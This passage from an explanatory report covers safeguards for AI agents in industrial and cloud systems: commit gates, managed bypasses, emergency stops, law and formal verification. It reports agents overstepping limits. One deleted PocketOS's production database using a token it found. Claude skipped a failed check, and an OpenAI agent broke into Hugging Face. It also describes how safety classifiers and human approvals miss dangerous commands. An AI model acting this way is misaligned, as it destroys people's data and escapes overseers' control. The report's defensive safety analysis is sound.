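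Du and colleagues describe a better design for a future facility-wide system. The host program could still ask the user for approval, but the service that carries out the action would enforce the answer. Each approval would apply to a specific target and change, and the service would check it again just before acting.

The accelerator that supplies the X-rays is harder to divide up. It has a single control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. Its agents mostly read data. Where they can write, software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each one. Agents currently act only in well-defined measurement procedures, and the system can't yet settle conflicts between two agents that try to use the same equipment.

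Scientific instruments suit the scheme well because mechanical stops can limit movement, shutters can block the beam, and refusing a scan usually causes only a delay.

### The PocketOS deletion

In cloud computing, agents already act with broad permissions, and there is no physical part, such as a valve, between a command and its effect. In one incident, an AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder described it two days later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

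The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the system, it encountered a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

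The agent also broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had put in its prompt, which is the weakest kind of check. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy, while rental customers arrived to collect cars for which it had no booking. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Abdelwahab mentions off-site disaster backups but doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them.

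Railway already had a safeguard, a 48-hour delay before erasing a deleted volume, but it applied only when a person deleted the volume on the website. If a program sent the same command through the programming interface, Railway erased the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In the support forum thread *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the recovery period applied only to deletions on the website. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions through the programming interface and to deletions of backups.

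Crane says customers had no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but accepts that the process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might have prevented this deletion, but it wouldn't help with an agent whose job includes deleting old volumes. A commit gate would require approval to delete the particular volume.

That approval is useful only if the person can tell what the volume contains. The request identified the volume by a long code that did not show whether it belonged to the test system or the live one. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause, but a person who saw only the code could make the same mistake. The approval screen should therefore show that the volume holds the live database, how much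 data is on it and where the latest separate backup is.

The 48-hour delay does much of what the water tank does, because it moves the commit point from the deletion request to the final erasure. Someone still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so under the new rule the data would have remained recoverable until Sunday. The delay is also implemented in software, so anyone who can change that software can remove it.

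### Changing a network safely

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It places a "verification wall" between an agent's proposal and its execution. A gate outside the model allows or denies each change based on the proposed action, the evidence the agent has collected, the operator's policy and a set of invariants, which are properties that must always hold.

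One common invariant is that network traffic never travels in a loop. Suppose router A sends traffic for a server through router B, and B sends it straight to the server. An agent proposes that B send the traffic through A, and A send it straight to the server. Neither arrangement contains a loop, but if B switches first, the two routers will send the traffic back and forth until A switches too.

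| Stage | If A changes first | If B changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A → B → server | A → B → server |
| After one change | A → server; B → server | A → B → A, a loop |
| After both | B → A → server | B → A → server |

A gate that checked only the final arrangement would approve either order. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants to hold at every intermediate stage.

The proposed gate can also include a risk score, which rises with the number of devices affected, the novelty of the change and the lack of tests for it. A change must score below a threshold and also pass the policy and invariant checks.

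Even if an execution gate's logic is correct, it covers only the policies and properties in its model of the network. Harm can still occur if the evidence is out of date, the checker is faulty, a device doesn't follow its command, or the model is missing something.

The design has also not been fully tested. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated systems that used language models for real operational tasks. Eight only read data or diagnosed problems, and five could propose or make limited changes. No evaluation covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback (returning to the previous arrangement).

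Refusing a network change usually leaves the network working, though during an outage it may prolong the failure. A bad change can also cut the connection engineers would use to reverse it. Some routers address this by restoring their old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. Like a delayed deletion, the change can be undone at first, but here it is undone automatically if nobody acts.

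### Physical barriers for data

The nearest equivalent to the tank valve is an offline backup, a copy on a tape or disk disconnected from any computer. An agent can't erase it with any command or token. If PocketOS had copied its database to a disk every night at 02:00 and then unplugged the disk, it would have lost 15 hours of data in a deletion at 17:00, compared with the three months missing from the backup it first restored.

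The disk is exposed while the copy is being made, so the company needs at least two and should never connect both at once. It also needs to keep some older copies. If it reuses seven disks in turn and an agent corrupts records for ten days before anyone notices, all seven copies will contain errors.

An offline backup also needs a reliable containment status. An "ejected" message shows only that the software sent the command, as with the indicator light at Three Mile Island. Somebody should check in person that the disk is on a shelf, away from the machine. Staff should also occasionally restore the backup on a separate computer to check that it is readable.

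Backups protect against loss but not disclosure. If an agent publishes customers' names, restoring the database doesn't make them private again. Keeping the agent's computer off any network that reaches the data is a better barrier against disclosure. A company can do this in its own server room, where staff can leave the cable to the live database unplugged and connect the agent only to the test system. A cloud customer usually can't, because the provider owns the cables and any computer on the internet can contact the provider's interface. The customer can still keep a backup with another company, under an account whose passwords are nowhere on the agent's machine.

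Hardware-held keys can keep an agent from approving its own commands. A security device stores a signing key that software can't copy, and it signs only when somebody presses a button. An agent couldn't produce a valid signature by searching files, as the agent at PocketOS did. But when the person presses the button to approve one request, an intruder on the computer may send a different one to be signed. A device with its own screen reduces this risk because it can show the name of the database before signing.

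The provider must also require the signature. If its interface still accepts an ordinary token for the same deletion, the agent can use that token to bypass the hardware key.

These measures work best against permanent loss. An unplugged backup doesn't keep a website running while staff restore the site, and no barrier of this kind can recall a sent email. For many cloud actions, the main protections available are a commit gate, a delay and a narrow set of permissions, all of which depend on software.

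### Where the scheme fits badly

The scheme is most clearly unsuited to fast protective actions. A gate is useful when waiting is safer than acting, but a short circuit or an overheating reactor becomes more dangerous the longer the response is delayed. Protective relays and safety instrumented systems should continue to handle these actions.

It is less clear whether the scheme suits cyber defence. If the KTH agent described earlier had to wait for approval before each reset, an intruder could spread while it waited. But a reset can disrupt the plant, so acting immediately isn't always safer. One compromise is to approve a short list of resets in advance, excluding any machine whose loss would endanger the plant, and to limit how many resets the agent can make in an hour.

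Systems that must keep running, such as electricity grids, present a different difficulty. Electricity supply has to match demand continuously. A 50-hertz grid might have 30,000 megawatts of generating capacity and enough energy stored in its spinning generators to supply that output for four seconds. If a plant producing 1,000 megawatts disconnects, the frequency at first falls by 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.2 hertz per second. Britain starts disconnecting customers automatically at 48.8 hertz. If the frequency kept falling at the same rate and nothing else responded, it would reach that level in about six seconds.

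If an agent were balancing a power grid, blocking all its commands could cause the blackout the gate was meant to prevent. The grid would need a simpler controller that takes over when the gate blocks commands, as Google's cooling system had. The same applies to disinfecting a continuous water supply or ventilating a patient.

A simpler backup controller must be ready before the agent starts work. It needs its own sensors and power, and it must be able to run the system for as long as repairs take. A plant that can't supply one shouldn't depend on the agent for continuous control. The agent can still advise, or adjust a target within limits that stay safe if no further command arrives.

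## Who may authorise, bypass or stop an action

People at the waterworks can intervene in the agent's dosing in three ways, which differ in when they take effect and what happens if nobody acts.

| Power | When it takes effect | Example at the waterworks | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing | Before the commit point | Signing a dose of 25 mg/l for batch 118 | The pump stays off |
| Bypassing | While the gate would otherwise block the pump | Bridging the gate's contact with a key switch | The gate keeps working |
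| Stopping | After the pump has started | Pressing a red button on the pump's panel | The pump keeps running |

An engineer who can both sign doses and bypass the gate can overdose a batch without anyone's help, so different people should hold those two powers. Anyone near the pump should be able to stop it, because a mistaken stop usually only delays a batch.

### Two-person rules and key custody

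A two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve the same action. In the launch centres for US Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Some banks divide a vault's combination between two employees.

The commit gate can apply this rule by requiring two signatures on the same digest, from two different people's keys. Each approver would carry a hardware device that holds their key. If both devices are kept together, one person can sign with both. An administrator who can register keys can also get around the rule by registering a second one for themselves, so registering a key should require two signatures as well.

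A strict approval rule can leave too few approvers available. If each approver is available 90% of the time, two named people are both available only 81% of the time. If any two of three people can sign, enough approvers are available 97% of the time.

Some keys, such as a master key for replacing lost devices, are used too rarely for anyone to carry. The works can divide such a key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. An engineer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the axis. Someone with only one point can't find the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in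 which a single share gives no information about the key.

The second signature adds little if the second person signs because the first one did. The approval software can hide each answer until both people have responded. It also helps if they look at different evidence, for example if one checks the sensor readings and the other checks the river-water test.

### What the 93% approval rate shows

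Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The 93% figure is often repeated, but Anthropic gives no sample size, time period or method for it.

An approval rate of 93% doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93 of every 100 commands were harmless and useful. Measuring carelessness requires data on how often users approve commands they should refuse.

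Anthropic later did this and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate had reached 97% by then, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, perhaps partly because a plan can contain more to disagree with than a single command.

For the experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

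Anthropic tested auto mode, in which a language model called a classifier reviews each action in place of the user, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Testers had refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. Even with their low success rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

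This is Anthropic's own study, and it supports the company's decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a disaster would have affected them little. An engineer approving a dose for a town has more reason to read what they're approving. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse after many prompts, since the stakes were the same throughout.

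The classifier isn't a good substitute for a signature at the waterworks either. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. A commit gate avoids this problem because the approval is for a specific action. In both articles, Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

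The results suggest that a plant should rarely ask for approval. According to Anthropic, permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At four batches a day, the waterworks would need four approvals. Its approval screen could show the new dose beside the previous one and make the approver type the number 25, which takes more attention than clicking a button.

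### Why plants need bypasses

Some safeguards would prevent a plant from ever starting if they were always active. For example, a pump may have an interlock that stops it when there is no flow, to keep it from running dry. There is no flow before the pump starts, so the interlock would block every attempt to start it. Engineers solve this with a start-up override that bypasses the interlock for perhaps the first 20 seconds and then expires automatically.

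Maintenance is the other common reason for a bypass. A technician who has replaced the motor at the waterworks may need to run it while the tank valve is in pieces. The valve's contact correctly blocks the pump, but the test is harmless if the technician has first shut off the chemical supply. Engineers call a temporary substitute for the bypassed safeguard, such as shutting off the supply, a compensating measure.

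If the works has no official way to run this test, the technician will probably use a piece of wire, which has no timer or warning light. A managed bypass is safer:

- The technician writes down the reason, the compensating measure and the end time, and a second person approves them.
- A key switch in the panel bridges one contact but cannot bridge both.
- A timer removes the bridge at the end time even if the technician has gone home.
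- While the bypass is active, a lamp at the pump and a message on the operators' screens show it, and a log records who turned the key and when.
- The outgoing shift reads the list of active bypasses to the incoming one.

The key switch should also disconnect the agent. A bypass lets people run the pump without the usual checks, which the agent does not need to do. If the agent were still connected and the technician had bridged the gate's contact, the agent could start the pump during the test without an approval. One of the incidents from which Anthropic adapted its examples shows why an agent must not control a bypass. When a command to install new software failed a preliminary check, Claude tried again with an option that skipped the check.

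Even well-managed bypasses weaken a safeguard. If technicians bridge a contact for eight hours a month while the pump can still run, the contact is out of action 1.1% of the time, which is 2.5 times the 0.44% calculated earlier for hidden failures. If they forget to remove the bridge for a month, the contact is out of action for 8.3% of the year.

### Bypasses left in place

In August 2008, a chemical vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, and two workers died. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed an interlock while restarting the unit. The interlock should have kept a pesticide called methomyl out of the vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough to break it down steadily. The operators bypassed it because the vessel's heater had trouble reaching that temperature. Methomyl built up and then reacted all at once.

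On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the fire pumps could start automatically. The crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the intakes would not suck them in. The pumps were on manual when the platform exploded on 6 July 1988, and nobody could reach the controls to start them. The disaster killed 167 people. The explosion may also have damaged the pumps, so automatic starting might not have saved the platform. On the neighbouring Claymore platform, the crew switched the pumps to manual only when divers were working near the intakes. The same precaution on Piper Alpha would have left the pumps on automatic much more of the time.

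A 2006 study for Germany's accident insurers estimated that people had disabled about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or temporarily. The estimate is rough because it came from asking people in the industry.

Users of Claude Code behave similarly. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command.

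In all these cases, the safeguard got in the way of ordinary work. The waterworks should therefore treat repeated requests for the same bypass as a fault report. If technicians ask for the bypass every week because the valve's switch sticks, the waterworks should replace the switch.

### Why an emergency stop is not a gate

The red button on the pump's panel removes power from the motor. At a dose of 250 mg/l the pump delivers 100 kilograms of chemical an hour, so if an operator presses the button after six minutes, 10 kilograms are already in the tank. If the commit gate had refused the command, none of it would have entered the tank.

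A stop also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, which would have been hard during the nine-second PocketOS deletion. If the person responsible for stopping an action is asleep, it continues, whereas a gate that requires a signature would keep it from starting.

Some machines can't stop instantly. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on to brake the machine, then cuts the power once it has stopped. If a large fan turning at 1,500 revolutions a minute takes ten seconds to slow evenly to a stop without braking, it makes another 125 turns after the power is cut, so braking may be safer.

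Like the disconnect relay, the button doesn't cancel commands the agent has already sent. Suppose the agent has scheduled a second controller to open the tank valve at 11:30. If an operator presses the red button at 10:30, the pump stops, but the second controller will still try to open the valve at 11:30. To prevent this, someone has to find and delete the stored command, or the lock on the valve has to block it.

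The emergency stop should withdraw every approval that the gate has not yet used. In He and Yu's design, operators could do this by raising the number that identifies the current round of withdrawals. Releasing the stop button should allow the pump to be restarted, but should not restart it. The gate should first require a new approval, because the old one was for a plant in a different condition.

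The waterworks needs one button to stop the pump and another to disconnect the agent. If the agent sends strange proposals while a good batch is running, staff can disconnect it and let the batch finish. If the chemical hose bursts, they need to stop the pump whatever the agent is doing.

### What the authorities ask for

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in industrial plants. The last of its four principles covers oversight and failsafe practices, and starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety". The agencies say operators should take part in critical decisions. They urge caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If an AI system changes the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from other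 sensors or changes in the plant's state.

The agencies also ask owners to decide in advance when a plant should return to control without AI, and to include in their safety procedures how to "bypass or replace an AI system". This means taking the AI system out of the plant, unlike bypassing a gate, which removes the check on it. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so a manual fallback is useful only if staff practise it.

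A commit gate would be one way to follow this advice, but the agencies' document is voluntary and doesn't require a signature for each action.

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces joint guidance on AI agents that six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published in May 2026. The guidance concentrates on agents built on language models and covers both attacks on agents and harm from the agents' own behaviour. It deals with agents in IT environments, so the December document remains more specific to a waterworks. It creates no legal duty to install a gate or a stop.

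On 20 August 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants human oversight of higher-risk activity and named people responsible for each agent's operation. Organizations should be able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC also advises against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent program. The advice is mainly about stopping agents, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

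### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws and bills requires a gate that checks each command an AI agent sends to a plant. Several require a way to stop something, but they differ in what has to stop and who has to stop it.

| Law or bill | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee in late November 2026 | A stop for the AI model |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Bills in both chambers; Senate fast-track attempt failed | A stop for the AI model |
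| Montana Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | Neither; a risk management policy |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | In force, but this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | A stop for the AI system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | A stop for most machines |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the US bills. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down.

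The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include an AI system disobeying its operator in critical infrastructure while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

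According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. A waterworks that only uses an agent would have no duties under the bill because it doesn't offer the system to anyone else.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

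Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and would leave control of the switch with the company. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

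Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply to AI development and would not add an execution gate or stop button to a plant.

Montana's law mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. It also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognized framework, such as NIST's. A utility could include a commit gate and a stop button in its policy, but the law doesn't require either.

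The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that only sets doses might not count as a safety component, and so might not be high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

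The AI Act requires confirmation by two people in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for infrastructure.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, whether or not they use AI. It exempts hand-held machines and those where a stop button would not reduce the risk. The stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The regulation also limits bypasses: if a machine has to run with a guard open, its mode switch must disable every other way of controlling it, and dangerous parts may move only while somebody holds down a control. Under the same principle, the agent at the waterworks would be disconnected during maintenance.

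### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

Supporters of a shutdown law argue that without one, companies might discover in an emergency that they can't turn their own systems off. A statement of support from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. There is some evidence that organizations using AI agents are unprepared too. In a survey by Kiteworks, a security software company, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the problem. The proposed US laws would also cover developers of large models rather than most of these organizations.

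Supporters also expect a commercial benefit. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, says a legal requirement would give customers controls they can verify, so they would not have to trust a vendor's promises. He accepts that a kill switch would not by itself make AI secure.

Rand Paul objected that a broad requirement could cover ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He would rather have a committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's concern applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act than to a law without thresholds, because its $100 million and $500 million thresholds exclude most software companies.

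Under the AI Kill Switch Act, each company is responsible for stopping only its own model. A company can stop a model that it runs on its own servers, but it usually can't stop a copy that somebody has downloaded, and a hostile agent might have interfered with the switch. Some engineers doubt that a shutdown would work. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares it to shutting down the whole internet, since people use so many different models and agents. This is a good argument against a universal switch, but the Act doesn't require one.

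The bill also might not have covered the incident that preceded it. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

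The most serious objection for infrastructure is that shutting down a model could itself cause harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could stop overnight if the government used the power too readily. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The rules could also provide for slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. But a federal official ordering a shutdown is unlikely to know whether a particular waterworks is halfway through a batch.

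A plant needs a fallback whether or not Congress acts, because a power cut or an unpaid bill could also take its AI provider offline. At the waterworks, the local controller can finish the approved batch, and staff can choose the next dose themselves.

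## How a gate can be shown to work

The people who sign doses at the waterworks need evidence that the gate will stop the pump from delivering any dose other than the one they signed. Approving a dose, sending the command and watching the pump start does not provide that evidence, because the pump would also start if both contacts had been replaced with wire.

The waterworks has to show that forbidden actions do not execute. The pump must stay off in eight of the nine combinations of approval and valve position. The test should also check that the pump runs in the ninth, where the command is permitted, because a pump with a blown fuse would stay off in all nine.

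Showing that a gate works by testing alone takes a very large number of trials. If a gate lets through a share p of forbidden commands, the chance that it refuses n random ones in a row is (1−p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is just under 5%. A run of 300 refusals therefore rules out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million refusals. An agent that searches for a gap doesn't choose its commands at random, so even three million might not be enough.

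Testers should also check the pump itself. A still motor and an unchanged weight in the chemical store are direct evidence that the pump did not run. A log entry that reads "refused" is weaker evidence, like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that a valve had been signalled to close.

| Demonstration | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The program refuses every forbidden command, including ones nobody has thought of | That the pump has no other route or faulty part |
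| Periodic proof test | The tested parts worked on the day | That they will work until the next test |
| Fault injection and refusal tests | The whole installation blocks the faults and commands that staff tried | How it responds to anything else |
| Exercise with real agents | How far particular agents got in a particular plant | That a better or more patient agent would get no further |

### A proof that covers every command

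Suppose the gate's program had a single rule: pass on a dose of 30 mg/l or less, and otherwise do nothing. If the agent requests more than 30, the program sends nothing, and if it requests any other dose, the program sends one within the limit. Those two cases cover every number, so nobody has to test 31 or 250, and the agent can't get a dose above the limit through by choosing its number cleverly.

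Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this reasoning to an agent framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions. They use Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks mathematical proofs about code. Their method has five steps:

1. They list the types of action the AI can request. At the waterworks these might be "read a sensor" and "set a dose", each with its own fields.
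2. They replace the AI with an empty procedure that may return any action of those types, with any values. The verifier has to allow for all of them, so the proof makes no assumption about the model's training, ability or intentions.
3. They write a policy that relates the requested action, and the state of the system before and after it, to the effect outside the program. A refused action counts as an event with no effect.
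4. They describe a simple abstract system and prove that it obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI requests.
5. They prove that each step of the detailed program corresponds to a step of the abstract system. The two match at the start, and if they match before a step they also match after it, so they match at every later step too.

Yearly tests missed the error in the imaginary gate that accepts everything from batch 1,000 onwards, but an attempt to prove that gate correct would fail because a proof has to hold for every batch number.

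The conclusion holds for the pump only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the listed actions, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This is complete mediation, which the proof assumes and cannot establish. If the agent's computer can also send raw Modbus messages to the pump's controller, the town can still get an overdose even though the theorem is true.

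### What Moon and Varshney verified

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents, through an interface with four types of action. They proved that the program lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified an agent framework this way before.

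Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney sent the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test is a useful check on the translation, but it relies on the program's own record of what it did.

Such proofs have traditionally required a lot of specialist work. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs in a largely automatic process. Each of the four runs, on two example workflows, used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The verifier, Dafny, took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. It rejects proofs that don't work, which reduces the risk of letting a language model write them.

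However, the verifier can't check whether the specification is right. A model that has seen the program might write a specification that describes what the program already does, including its mistakes. Moon and Varshney therefore had the model write the safety property without access to the code. They also deliberately damaged each proof and confirmed that Dafny rejected it.

Even so, one property passed without guaranteeing anything. It concerned a workflow whose data had no matching field in the template for safety properties. In a comparison run where the model could see the code, the model left the corresponding field blank, so the property was true only because there was nothing to check. At the waterworks, "every dose in the log has a signature" would be true of a program that never writes a dose to the log. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each such field can contain something.

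This method would suit the commit gate at the waterworks because the gate handles few types of command. Moon and Varshney stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. If one permitted action is "run any shell command", a proof that the agent uses only permitted actions rules out very little.

Their model of the program also leaves out timing, hardware faults and simultaneous events, so it would not by itself rule out two copies of a command using the same nonce at once. Everything beneath the program also has to work. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let users gain privileges they should not have had. An intruder who exploited a flaw like that could replace the verified gate with an unverified one. A proof about the program also can't show whether a contact has welded shut.

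### Testing the hardware for hidden faults

A proof test is a periodic physical test, not a mathematical proof, used to find dangerous failures that have gone unnoticed. In a typical test of a safety instrumented system, technicians push a sensor's reading past its threshold, then check that the logic responds and that the valve closes fully and quickly enough. They repair whatever has failed and return the system to service.

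Tests are meant to find a failure before an emergency exposes it, so HSE advises testing considerably more often than emergencies occur. An agent that sends a bad command every minute would make this impossible, because nobody can test the contacts every few seconds.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why tests miss failures. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Technicians can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Some faults can't be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is too weak to detect them.

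Tests of duplicated equipment can easily miss a fault. If a technician withdraws the approval and opens the tank valve at the same time, the pump stops even when one of its two contacts has welded shut. Each contact therefore needs a separate test while the other is closed.

Proof test coverage is the fraction of dangerous hidden failures that a test can find. According to Control Global's *SIS* (2018), people commonly assumed 100% coverage, although approval bodies often give a lower figure for the recommended test, even for new equipment.

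If each safeguard at the waterworks has one dangerous hidden failure per million hours and a perfect yearly test, its average failure probability is 0.0044. If the test finds only 70% of such failures and the rest stay hidden until technicians replace the equipment after ten years, the average is 0.0162, about 3.7 times as high. The calculation is 0.7 × LT/2 + 0.3 × 10LT/2 = 0.0031 + 0.0131, where L is the failure rate and T is one year in hours.

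That is nearly four times as high, and it moves the safeguard from the range for safety integrity level 2 to the range for level 1. Testing monthly instead of yearly would only reduce the figure to 0.0134. Most of the risk comes from failures the test can't find, so a better test would help much more than a more frequent one. In an HSE example with a full test every four years and partial tests in between, the untested part also accounts for most of the failure probability by the end of the fourth year.

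Field data are patchy but give reason for caution. They include the 61508 Association's figures on leaking valves and Hauge and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual failure rates. HSE notes that tests in the chemical industry sometimes leave failures undetected, but gives no rate. These data describe valves, sensors and similar equipment, so they can inform an estimate for the tank valve but not for the gate's program.

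### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and check that the system still goes to its safe state. In a refusal test, they send a command that the gate should reject. The waterworks can run both tests with the chemical supply disconnected and the pump drawing drinking water, so that a failed test harms nobody.

Staff should run the first test below before and after each of the others. If the pump can't start at all, its failure to start isn't evidence that the gate works. Unless the table states otherwise, the approval is valid and the tank valve is shut, so only one condition is wrong at a time.

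| What staff do | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Approve and send 25 mg/l | The pump starts and runs at the rate for 25 mg/l |
| Send 26 mg/l with an approval for 25 | The pump stays off |
| Sign and send 31 mg/l | The pump stays off, because the limit is 30 |
| Hold an approved command for six seconds before sending it | The pump stays off, because the approval has expired |
| Send two copies of a command at once, and a third after the batch | Only one batch runs |
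| Without an approval, try to start the pump from the operators' screen, the engineering workstation and the repair connection | The pump stays off each time |
| Write a set point of 250 straight to the controller during a batch | The pump's rate doesn't change |
| Open the tank valve slightly, then send an approved command | The pump stays off |
| Open the tank valve during a batch | The pump stops within a second |
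| Cut the cable to the valve's switch during a batch | The pump stops |
| Freeze the flow reading that the gate receives, then send an approved command | The pump stays off once the reading is too old |
| Cut the gate's power during a batch, then restore it | The pump stops and stays off until somebody approves a new command |
| Freeze the gate's program during a batch | The watchdog timer stops the pump within about two seconds |
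| Stop the gate's clock, then send an expired command | The pump stays off |

The last test is harder than it looks because a stopped clock still gives a plausible time. The gate can detect the fault only by comparing the clock with a second timer.

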